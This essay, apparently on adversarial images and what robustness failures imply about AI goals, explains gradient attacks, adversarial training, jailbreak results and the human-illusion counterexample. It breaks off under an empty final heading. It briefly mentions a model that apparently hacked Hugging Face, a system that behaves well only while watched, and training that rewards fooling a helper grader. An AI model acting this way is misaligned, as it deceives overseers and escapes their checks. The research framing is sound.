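# Human susceptibility to adversarial images, intact human goals, and what robustness failures say about AI motives

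## Perception, goals and inputs built to cause mistakes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation to make a system give a wrong answer. In a standard example, a neural network (a program that gets its numerical settings from training on data) correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker changes the brightness of each pixel by too little for a person to notice, and the network labels the new picture a gibbon. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found a perturbation for every image they tried, and made one network label a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich".

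Inputs built to cause mistakes concern security engineers. They have also led people to ask whether AI systems that are so easily fooled, and that developers keep failing to fix, are likely to be pursuing the wrong goals. Answering this requires separating what a system takes its input to show from what it is trying to bring about, because "failure" can refer to a problem with either.

### How an attacker makes a perturbation

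Training a network means adjusting its internal settings, called weights, to reduce its error, or loss, a number that is low when the network gives a high probability to the right label. For each weight, the training program calculates how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The full list of these rates is called the gradient. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, does the same calculation for the pixels, and then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the error.

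Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, boiled this down to a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its right label, L the error and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, not its steepness, so every pixel goes up or down by exactly ε (epsilon), the perturbation size. Later attackers mostly take many small steps and bring the image back within the size limit after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this repeated version as about the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a common image network, ResNet-50, on 1,000 images, changing no pixel value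 by more than 16 on the 0–255 brightness scale. One big step fooled the network on 49.2% of the images, and ten small steps fooled it on 99.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a network only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The input is a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 2/255 of the full brightness range, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by about 3.9, although each pixel contributes less than a ten-thousandth. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the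 same reasoning to apply to them.

In practice too, random noise causes fewer mistakes than perturbations designed to cause them. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. When they used perturbations built against a particular network, which were about one-sixteenth as large, that network got none right.

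A version of the result holds even for untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that if a convolutional network (the usual design for images) has random weights, a single gradient step on the image will flip its answer to a yes-or-no question with probability at least 0.95. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on their widths and a smooth response function in each unit. The step is tiny, with a length of roughly the image's own length as a vector divided by the square root of its number of entries. Since such a network has not been trained, its mistakes can hardly come from a training goal.

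### Measuring how small is small

Calling a perturbation small means little without stating the measure and the scale of pixel values. The two most common measures are L∞, the largest change to any pixel, and L2 (Euclidean distance), the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

If four grey pixels, each with brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, are changed to 103, 98, 100 and 101, the changes are +3, −2, 0 and +1. The largest change is 3, and the Euclidean distance is √(9 + 4 + 0 + 1) = √14, or about 3.7. Many papers use a scale from 0 to 1, on which these two numbers are about 0.012 and 0.015.

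The two measures can rank the same two changes differently. Turning one pixel from black to white in the 224 by 224 image gives a largest change of 255, the maximum possible, and a Euclidean distance of 255. Shifting every pixel by 2 instead gives a largest change of only 2 but a Euclidean distance of 2 × 224 = 448. A person would spot the white dot and miss the overall shift. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses both measures and warns that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

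Differences in units also make perturbation sizes hard to compare. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their panda perturbation a size of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step of an ordinary image file after their network converts the pixels. On the 0-to-1 scale, that step is about 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root-mean-square change, which is the Euclidean distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner treat root-mean-square change and Euclidean distance as the same quantity, but they differ by a factor of 224 for a 50,176-pixel image.

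An adversarial perturbation has to cause a mistake, but it doesn't have to be invisible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out that if it had to be imperceptible, or had to make a machine depart from human judgement, then by definition nobody could build one against a person. They counted an answer as a mistake when it differed from the label people gave the original image. Small perturbations are convenient for this because they are assumed to leave the true object unchanged.

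### Transfer and adversarial training

The gradient recipe needs the network's weights, which an attacker often does not have. But a perturbation built against one system can transfer, meaning that it also works on another system the attacker had no access to. Szegedy and colleagues already saw perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the same data, which would be odd if these mistakes were accidents of a particular training run.

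Transfer is partial, though, and depends heavily on how alike the two systems are. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack that fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%. It fooled a vision transformer, which has a rather different internal design, on 7.5%. A refined method raised the transformer figure to 46.3% while doing slightly worse on ResNet-50 (97.5%). Attacking several networks at once also helps, because a perturbation that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth, as Elsayed and colleagues noted from earlier work. Human vision differs greatly from the attacker's network and nobody can read its weights, so any attack on people with these methods has to rely on transfer.

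Adversarial training is the main defence. Developers train the network on perturbed inputs with the right labels attached, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and S for the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner part is the attack, a search for the worst δ in S. The outer part is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.25 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, and this training cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the resulting network did make a mistake, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%. Small colour photographs were harder, and the best network that Mądry and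 colleagues trained on them got 46% right under their strongest attack.

Even a perfect solution would guarantee robustness only against attacks within the set S. Adversarially training one network can also help attackers fool others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared adversarially trained and ordinary networks across 36 designs and reports that perturbations built on the adversarially trained ones transferred markedly better to other networks.

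### Percept and goal

All of these attacks work on a system's reading of its input. To see what that leaves untouched, picture an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, as working in two stages:

p = f(x)

a = the action that U ranks highest, given p

The agent forms a percept p = f(x) from an input x, which is what it takes the input to show, rightly or wrongly. It then ranks the available actions by its goal U, given p, and takes the highest-ranked one. If a perturbation δ changes only the percept, to p′ = f(x + δ), the agent may choose a different and much worse action even though U is unchanged. The reverse case is a misaligned goal, where p is right but U differs from what the developers intended.

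Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a similar formal model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, a numerical score of how well they are doing. An adversary replaces the true state of the world, s, with a false observation, ν(s), but leaves the reward rule unchanged. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), while the next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state s. In their example, a car with a slightly inaccurate location sensor plans a route that would be sensible from the reported location and drives into a wall. They also describe a toy world with three states, in which the best policy for accurate observations earns nothing once the adversary swaps the observations around, while an agent that acts at random still earns something.

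In their model, however, the reward comes from outside the agent, from whoever scores its behavior. The trained agent is a single function from observations to actions, and nobody has shown that it contains a separate part that corresponds to U. The two-stage scheme is a way of thinking about agents, and whether real AI systems are divided into those two stages is an empirical question.

Suppose two drivers each hit a person crossing the same street at dusk. The first badly wants to spare pedestrians but mistook the person for a shadow. The second saw a person and did not care. An onlooker could not tell them apart from the collision alone. Say both drivers count braking as 1 unit of inconvenience, and the first counts hitting someone as 1,000 units while the second counts it as 0. When the first driver thinks she sees a shadow, she compares 0 for driving on with 1 for braking, and drives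 on. When she sees a pedestrian, she compares 1,000 with 1, and brakes. The second driver drives on whatever he sees, because he always compares 0 with 1.

Percepts usually come in degrees, so let q be the probability a driver gives to the figure being a person. The first driver, who rates hitting someone as 1,000 times as bad as braking, brakes whenever q is above 0.001. A third driver, who rates it as only 5 times as bad, brakes when q is above 0.2. If a trick of the light lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1 for both drivers, both are misled, but only the third hits the pedestrian. So even in a scheme that keeps percept and goal strictly separate, the goal affects how much misperception it takes to cause a disaster.

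### The correction test

You could tell the two drivers apart by shouting "that's a person!", because only the first would brake. The correction test generalises this by giving a system the true facts and checking whether it then acts as it should. If it does, the fault was probably in its perception.

The idea fits a well-known definition of alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges, because the assistant believes the boss likes apples. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because the assistant was trying to do what the boss wanted. Telling the assistant about the preference would correct the mistake.

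The test is harder to run on machines. An image classifier does nothing but assign labels, so telling it the truth means giving it the answer, which leaves no behavior to observe. A more capable agent may reject the correction, perhaps sensibly, since an attacker could forge a warning as easily as an image. It would then keep behaving badly even though its goal was fine. More worryingly, a system with misaligned goals could pass the test, because once it learns what its overseers know, it has a reason to behave well for as long as it expects them to be watching. These difficulties are now practical. The first question listed in *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post from August 2026, is whether the model knew that OpenAI, its developer, did not want it to carry out the hack.

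Christiano raises a more basic difficulty, which is that it is unclear what "motive" means for an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective that training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximise fitness. He also doubts that talk of alignment means much for very weak systems. The panda classifier may well be one of these, in which case its mistakes would be poor evidence for or against any claim about AI goals.

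Nobody disputes that people have goals. Optical illusions mislead them, and Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations designed to fool neural networks also sway people who see an image for a fraction of a second, yet neither seems to change what people want. If so, the fact that a system can be fooled does not show that its goals are bad.

There are three views on how far that argument goes. The first treats the long record of researchers proposing, breaking and patching defences, only for them to be broken again, as a warning about AI motives. The second holds that this record is weak evidence about goals, because a person fooled by an adversarial image keeps the same goals. The third holds that the human case is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can influence human goals too.

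## The view that broken defences are a warning about AI motives

Some people who work on AI safety take more than a decade of proposed, broken and patched defences as a warning. Telling a cat from a bowl of guacamole is about as simple a human judgement as a developer could teach a machine, and everybody agrees on the right answer. Human values are harder to state, and people disagree about them. They argue that if machines keep learning the simple judgement in subtly wrong ways, developers have little reason to trust that a system has learned human values correctly, however well it behaves in ordinary use.

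### Carlini's talk to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has written many papers showing that other people's defences fail. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he presented his field to alignment researchers as a warning and told them he recognised their problem: "it's relatively easy to take a model and make it look like it's aligned". A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request when someone asks plainly, then answer it when asked another way. Developers want models to behave well in the worst case, but they observe good behaviour in ordinary cases.

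Carlini's field should have had the easier job. An image defence has a simple goal, which is to give the altered picture its original label. Testing it takes the same gradient calculation that trained the network, so "if you can train your model, you can attack your model". Ordinary software has no equivalent test, and people have to hunt for bugs one at a time. Even so, researchers kept publishing defences that did not work.

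Carlini gave one example, from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. The defended network classified 92% of small colour photographs correctly. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack code, which should have lowered that figure, it rose to 100% on the images he used. The defenders had an explanation for this in their paper. Carlini reasoned that if changing the images in one direction improved accuracy, changing them in the opposite direction should reduce it. He changed a single character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

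He also looked at the best papers, since bad ones are easy to find. The top score under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, rose roughly in a straight line until 2020, and he was optimistic. Over the next four years it flattened out. By his count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem.

Carlini expected language models to be harder still. Nobody has a formula that equals 1 when a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't change it gradually as they can with pixels. An audience member suggested that text might be easier to defend because it has far fewer possible inputs than images do. Carlini agreed that it might, but worried that nobody would be able to tell. He can find out in two days whether an image defence works, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for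 a language model. He advised picking alignment problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

Carlini thinks about attackers because they give an estimate of the worst case. If someone trying hard to make a model deceive its user can't do it, he reasons, the model won't do it by accident. He did not claim that a network has bad motives because someone can fool it. An attacker's success does not show that the failure would ever happen without the attacker, since random noise causes far fewer mistakes than designed perturbations do. A broken defence therefore removes a reassurance about how a system will behave, but without further evidence it does not reveal the system's motives.

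### The record up to 2026

"Plateau" is a fair word for robustness on images, though the plateau is well above the starting point. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, against an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale (about 3% of the range), the most robust classifier gets 75.28% of images right, up from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. The newest CIFAR-10 classifiers in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the same classifier gets 93.6% right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

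Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences for language models and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field has moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Carlini co-authored both papers, so they are not independent of his talk.

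Government testers found much the same weakness, along with some improvement. In December 2025 the British government published the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. The institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But for some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares the cost of reliably breaking four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, and they found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000.

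Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, but they distinguish fewer failures on average from security against the worst case, which they think has barely improved. Still, a history of failure doesn't have to continue. Codebreakers beat one cipher after another for centuries, and in 1999 they broke the Data Encryption Standard of 1975. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, dates from 2001 and remains unbroken after intense scrutiny.

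### Adversarial images as a small alignment problem

One version of the warning treats adversarial images as a small-scale example of the alignment problem. People can recognise a tortoise or a parrot, but nobody can write down how they do it. Developers teach a network this skill by example, using huge numbers of labelled pictures, and its answers come to match people's on almost all images. On the images where they differ, the network can be completely wrong and completely confident. Nobody would come across these images by chance, but anyone who searches for them can find them easily.

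People likewise have values that they cannot fully write down. Developers also pass these on by example, and ordinary tests sample typical cases. If the analogy holds, solving alignment will require solving something like image robustness, and images are a good place to practise because they have fixed benchmarks and clear right answers. Carlini also thinks that alignment may contain the adversarial example problem, but he gives nearly the opposite advice, that researchers should look for alignment problems that don't contain it.

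In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to solve the small problem with a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It processes several copies of each image at different resolutions, adds noise, and combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers. It scored well against a standard set of attacks. It also seemed to process images in a human-like way, because changing a blank image to make the network classify it as a cat produced cat-like features.

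Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used known techniques to build an attack suited to the design. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8, accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11%. Fort found that a bug in an earlier version of their evaluation had allowed perturbations ten times too large. The corrected result still shows that a network can appear to use human features yet have little robustness, much as a model can look aligned without being so.

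The analogy does not specify what carries over from images to motives. People draw three different conclusions from robustness failures, often without separating them: that AI systems have concepts unlike ours, that training removes only the failures developers know about, and that a system others can exploit is dangerous whatever its motives.

### The argument from alien concepts

When a person passes a bar exam, we can reasonably infer a good deal that the exam didn't test, because the person's mind works much like the examiner's. According to the argument from alien concepts, this inference isn't safe for AI. A network that labels ordinary photographs correctly may be using a category that matches "bird" only on such photographs. Goals depend on concepts, since a system can't aim to protect people without some notion of what a person is. So a goal learned from examples may also match ours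 only in the cases someone has checked.

There is decent evidence for the first half. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on what adversarial examples imply for alignment, describes an experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial images with the wrong labels (roughly, birds that an attack had turned into "bicycles", labelled "bicycle"). The network then did well on normal photographs with normal labels. The patterns that people don't notice must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture, and the network was using that information successfully.

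Making networks robust doesn't remove the difference. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust classifiers labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each classifier agreed with them about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time.

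The near-chance figure is less damning than it looks, because the two classifiers disagreed about every picture and people could choose only between their two labels. Each choice matched exactly one classifier, so the classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%. A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. On these pictures, which were chosen to be difficult, they still agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other (67.3% versus 81.3% of the time).

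The second half of the argument, from concepts to goals, is much less secure. The mismatch may come from sensory machinery. A network takes in a grid of pixel values, so it may pick up different surface detail without having a different idea of what a bird is. It also matters whether the odd concept affects the system's beliefs or its goals. Suppose a robot's job is to keep people safe. If it mistakes a person for a mannequin, telling it the truth fixes the problem. If it learned to care about human-shaped objects instead, it will keep rescuing mannequins from a fire after someone has told it that they are plastic. Only the second robot fails this correction test, because its goal is misaligned. Image classifiers provide evidence about the first kind of error.

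*Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a reason to worry about the second kind anyway. A learned measure of which actions are good might be right on nearly every natural case and still be unsafe once a system uses it to search for the best action. Suppose the measure is wrong about one plan in a million, and rates those plans above all the others. An agent that considers a thousand random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding a bad one. An agent that considers ten million will find about ten, and it will choose one of them because they score highest. The agent's own search finds the errors, without an outside attacker. This is the best argument for drawing conclusions about motives from adversarial examples, and it depends on the agent's goal having flaws like those of an image classifier.

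In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano already disagreed about whether scaling up would make networks robust. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, predicted in a comment on Christiano's research plans that training by gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a system learned, and that no realistic increase in computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that getting every perturbed image right takes only a bigger network and more data than getting most of them right, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans cautiously towards Christiano, because perturbations built against robust networks also change what people see.

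### The argument from patching

Adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of attack its developers thought of, whatever concepts the network learns. Developers often deal with bad behaviour in language models similarly, by finding examples and training against them. If this method leaves unknown failures in image classifiers, it may also leave them in the goals of language models.

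More testing does not necessarily reveal that a network has learned the wrong boundary. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million test points. Its boundary was still wrong along most axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. A person would have needed far fewer points to notice that only the distance from the centre matters.

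Training against a test can also teach a system to pass it without much improving the property the test is meant to measure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, cites a case in which adversarial training on small perturbations produced networks that defeated the usual attacks but were still highly vulnerable to perturbations made on a different network. For goals, the parallel would be a system that learns to behave well in the kinds of situations its developers use for testing.

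This argument concerns motives, because it is about whether training can install the goal developers intend. But its evidence from images is about a training method, and the failures that remain in images after that training are failures of perception. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that adversarial training needs a list of what the attacker may do and a supply of right answers, and that nobody has either for a powerful system trying to improve the whole world. That makes the prospects for goal training look worse, but it also makes the image case a less exact guide to them. Rando and colleagues discuss a difference that might favour language models. A classifier has to say "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers altogether. They doubt this helps much, since many different answers can convey the same dangerous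 knowledge.

### The argument from exploitability

FAR.AI's essay argues instead that even an AI that "genuinely has our best interests at heart" is unsafe if someone can trick it into acting against them. A hostile government or another AI would have strong reason to try. Being very capable does not protect an AI from this. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that FAR.AI's researchers had trained to exploit it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A wrong goal is unlikely to explain those losses, because winning at Go is about as clear a goal as a developer can set.

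On motives, the essay concedes that most adversarial examples "feel more like incompetence", in that the system has misunderstood something about the world. FAR.AI's researchers do not expect the exploitation of AI systems to directly cause a catastrophe. Some exploitable flaws also do little harm. In their toy example, a self-driving car earns 1 point for arriving, earns 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and loses 10 for crashing. An attacker with stickers can waste the passenger's time but gains nothing by causing a crash.

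The essay's main worry also involves motives, though indirectly. Developers often train one AI, the main system, using scores from a second AI, the helper, which stands in for a human judge. Training rewards the main system for whatever raises the score, including anything that fools the helper, and helpers that score text do give high marks to some gibberish. A helper with good goals can still train the main system to pursue the wrong thing because the helper is easy to fool. In this sense, the risk in the essay's title, a world of vulnerable systems, is a risk of misaligned goals, but the bad goals belong to the main system, which does the fooling.

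The human counterexample is that people keep their goals when an image fools them. It is an objection to the argument from alien concepts, specifically to the step from misreading the world to wanting the wrong things. It does not answer the argument from exploitability, since a well-meaning guard will still open the door to someone with a good enough forged pass. It also has little bearing on patching, which depends on how developers train a system rather than on what its mistakes reveal.

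## The view that a fooled observer keeps the same goals

The human counterexample starts from something that anyone who has looked at an optical illusion has experienced. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some images make people misjudge what they are looking at, and these include images that an attacker built to fool a neural network.
2. A person who misjudges such an image keeps the goals he or she already had.
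3. Some of the people who misjudge these images have good goals.
4. Misjudging an image is no more a sign of bad goals in an AI system than it is in a person.

Conclusion: the fact that an AI system misjudges such images does not show that its goals are misaligned.

The short version of the argument, that people are fooled yet keep their goals, fails because it leaves out the last two premises. Goals can last without being good. A cruel man who misjudges the length of a line is still cruel afterwards. Much the same is true of a network under attack, because the attacker changes the input and not the weights. If training put any goals into those weights, good or bad, they are still there after the attack.

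### Illusions and sealed perception

The Müller-Lyer figure has two horizontal lines of equal length, one with inward-pointing arrowheads at its ends and the other with outward-pointing ones. The line with the inward-pointing arrowheads looks longer, and it still does after you measure both with a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* gives this as the classic illustration of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called informational encapsulation. Fodor held that vision is a module, a specialised part of the mind that works from its own limited store of information and has no access to the knowledge, stored elsewhere, that the lines are equal.

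The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim about what he called early vision, the stage that works out the shapes and layout of a scene. He held that a person's expectations, knowledge and desires do not affect what this stage computes. They can act before it, by directing attention, and after it, when the person decides what the object is.

This account suits the human counterexample. If seeing and wanting depend on separate machinery, a fault in one need not be a fault in the other. Suppose a carpenter has to cut two shelves to match the two Müller-Lyer lines. Going by eye, she cuts one too long. Once she has measured the lines, she cuts the shelves equal, although the lines look as unequal as ever. She passes the correction test without ever seeing the figure correctly, because she acts on what she believes and not on how things look. (The two-stage scheme of percept and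 goal has no separate place for such a belief, which is one way in which it is too simple for people.)

But Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that what people know and want does not affect what they perceive. The human counterexample needs the reverse claim, that a mistaken perception does not affect what people want, and their account doesn't establish that. In ordinary life, perception affects desire all the time. Someone who mistakes a stranger for an old enemy will want to leave the room. We would still say that his goals have not changed, because he wanted to avoid his enemy all along and is wrong only about who is in the room. So the premise that goals stay intact is plausible for lasting goals but false for momentary wants.

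The main objection to the sealed account is that experiments seem to show beliefs and desires changing what people see. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards with the colours swapped, and some viewers reported a red spade as purple or brown, as if expectation had mixed with the image. Many philosophers and psychologists have since rejected the sealed account because of experiments like this. The psychologist Chaz Firestone defends it in his *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* (2019). He reports case studies from this literature, on topics that include morality, emotion and racial classification, and argues that other factors explain the findings.

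Critics also deny that the Müller-Lyer figure proves as much as Fodor thought. Edward (2011), in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions*, points out that the usual argument assumes a belief could affect the experience only by removing the illusion, when it might affect the experience in some other way while the lines still look unequal. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability of the Visual System*, object that a visual system closed to current beliefs may still be open to influence over a longer period.

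For adversarial images, the most important objection is that the seal against knowledge and desire covers only early vision. In *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), Cathleen Moore replied to Pylyshyn that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one his opponents mostly had in mind. A person fooled by an adversarial image will typically call a cat a dog, which is a mistake of recognition. On Pylyshyn's own account, recognition comes after the sealed stage, and knowledge and desire do play a part in it. An illusion about the length of a line is therefore weak evidence about how such mistakes arise. The human counterexample doesn't depend on the seal, though, since it requires only that the mistake not change the person's goals.

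### How illusions differ from adversarial images

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, sort illusions into five families: colour and brightness, geometry, depth, motion, and a mixed group. Many illusions come from a rule that usually works well. For example, the visual system judges brightness by comparison with the surroundings, which helps objects look the same in different light. The same rule makes two identical grey patches look different on a dark and a light background. Some illusions are useful. People see exaggerated contrast where a lighter area meets a darker one, which helps radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues.

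Illusions are also stable. The lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal after an hour of staring, but you can learn to recognise the figure and measure them. An adversarial perturbation gives no such warning, because the attacker calculates a new one for each image. The attacker can often choose the wrong answer in advance too. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, made a network label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Nobody can make people see an ostrich in an arbitrary photograph by drawing a few lines on it.

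A blog post, *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, treats illusions and adversarial images as the same phenomenon, because each illusion exploits an assumption the visual system learned from ordinary scenes. One reader objected that attackers can make a network misclassify an image in almost any way they like, whereas illusions cause only a few kinds of error, which are easy to interpret and usually easy to notice. The post's author replied that many illusions work on only some people, much as most adversarial images fool only one network, and that people can defeat many illusions by moving around and looking again.

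The answer has some merit, because attackers can't compute gradients through a human brain. They have to design images against neural networks and hope the same images fool people, so human vision could have many weak points that nobody knows how to find. But the attacks built so far fool machines far more easily than people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes networks, after more than a decade of work on defences, as "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

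Yang and colleagues report that classifiers trained only to recognise objects in natural photographs sometimes respond to illusions of brightness and size roughly as people do. They also describe a test in which researchers copied a famous illusion where two equal arcs look unequal, but made one arc longer. GPT-4o and Qwen, two models that process both images and text, wrongly called the difference an illusion. Their knowledge of the famous figure seems to have overridden what the picture showed, whereas knowing about the Müller-Lyer illusion can't change how it looks to a person.

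Illusions therefore show only that well-meaning people misperceive things in a limited number of predictable ways, whereas networks can be made to misperceive almost anything. A closer parallel has to come from experiments in which perturbations designed to fool networks also swayed people.

### Whether goals stay intact

No study of illusions or adversarial images appears to have measured people's goals before and after they saw the images. Experimenters record which label a person chooses, and sometimes how quickly. The claim that the person's goals stayed the same is an inference, based mostly on participants continuing to do the task.

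The inference that a fooled observer keeps the same goals is reasonable, although a button press is weak evidence for it. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog may press the same button as someone who sees the cat but no longer cares about answering correctly. Their mistakes help to tell them apart, because someone who has stopped trying should make all kinds of mistakes, while someone who sees the image differently should tend to choose the attacker's label. But this is evidence only about the goal of answering correctly, and does not directly show whether the person's honesty, love for her children or political views have changed.

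An experiment could test whether seeing adversarial images changes people's goals. Researchers would ask participants about their values and give them choices with real stakes, such as dividing money with a stranger. Half the participants would then see adversarial images, and the other half would see images with random noise of the same size. Everyone would then make similar choices again. Hardly anyone would expect a difference after a few hundred images, which may be why nobody has run the experiment. A null result would also leave open how years of exposure to images or messages chosen to influence people might affect them, which is what concerns people who doubt that human goals are safe from attack.

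The premise that a fooled observer keeps the same goals rests on common sense. Billions of people have seen illusions, and there are no known cases of the Müller-Lyer figure changing anyone's values. This is good evidence that a brief misperception leaves lasting goals unchanged, but much weaker evidence that inputs can't change what people want.

### What one counterexample can refute

One kind person who misjudges an adversarial image is enough to refute the claim that every system that can be fooled has misaligned goals. But it barely weakens the claim that systems that can be fooled are more likely to have misaligned goals, because that claim is about frequencies. Similarly, one heavy smoker who lives to 95 refutes the claim that smoking always kills people early, but not the claim that it makes an early death more likely.

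Suppose an attack fools 60 of 100 AI systems with good goals and 90 of 100 with bad goals. Of the 150 fooled systems, 90 (60%) have bad goals, compared with 50% of all 200. Learning that a system can be fooled therefore makes bad goals a little more likely, even though 60 of the fooled systems are counterexamples to "fooled, therefore misaligned". If the attack had fooled 90 systems of each kind, learning this would not have changed the probability. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the two rates differ, which one fooled person with good goals doesn't reveal.

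Defenders of the human counterexample can cite more than a single case. The Müller-Lyer illusion fools very many people, and nobody has suggested that it works better on cruel people than on kind ones. Being fooled therefore seems to carry almost no information about a person's goals.

The premise that AI systems are like people in the relevant way is open to doubt. Kind and cruel people have much the same visual system, and what makes them kind or cruel mostly lies elsewhere. But a developer may use one training process to shape both how an AI system reads its inputs and what it pursues, so a weakness in that process could show up in both. Researchers who accept the argument from alien concepts believe roughly this. The human case doesn't show that they are right, but it can't refute them either, because people don't learn to see and to care through a single process.

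Most people worried by broken defences make the weaker claim, and objections to it have to be about how strong the evidence is. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this kind of objection. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the strange behaviour of current AI systems under jailbreaks as a guide to how smarter systems would behave in new environments. The essay argues that reactions to exotic, adversarial inputs show little about what to expect from superintelligent systems.

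The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, says that people who worry about alignment often count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count its absence as evidence that alignment is easy. If a model's bad answers to unusual inputs are evidence about its motives, its good answers to them must be too.

### Values that never meet the attack

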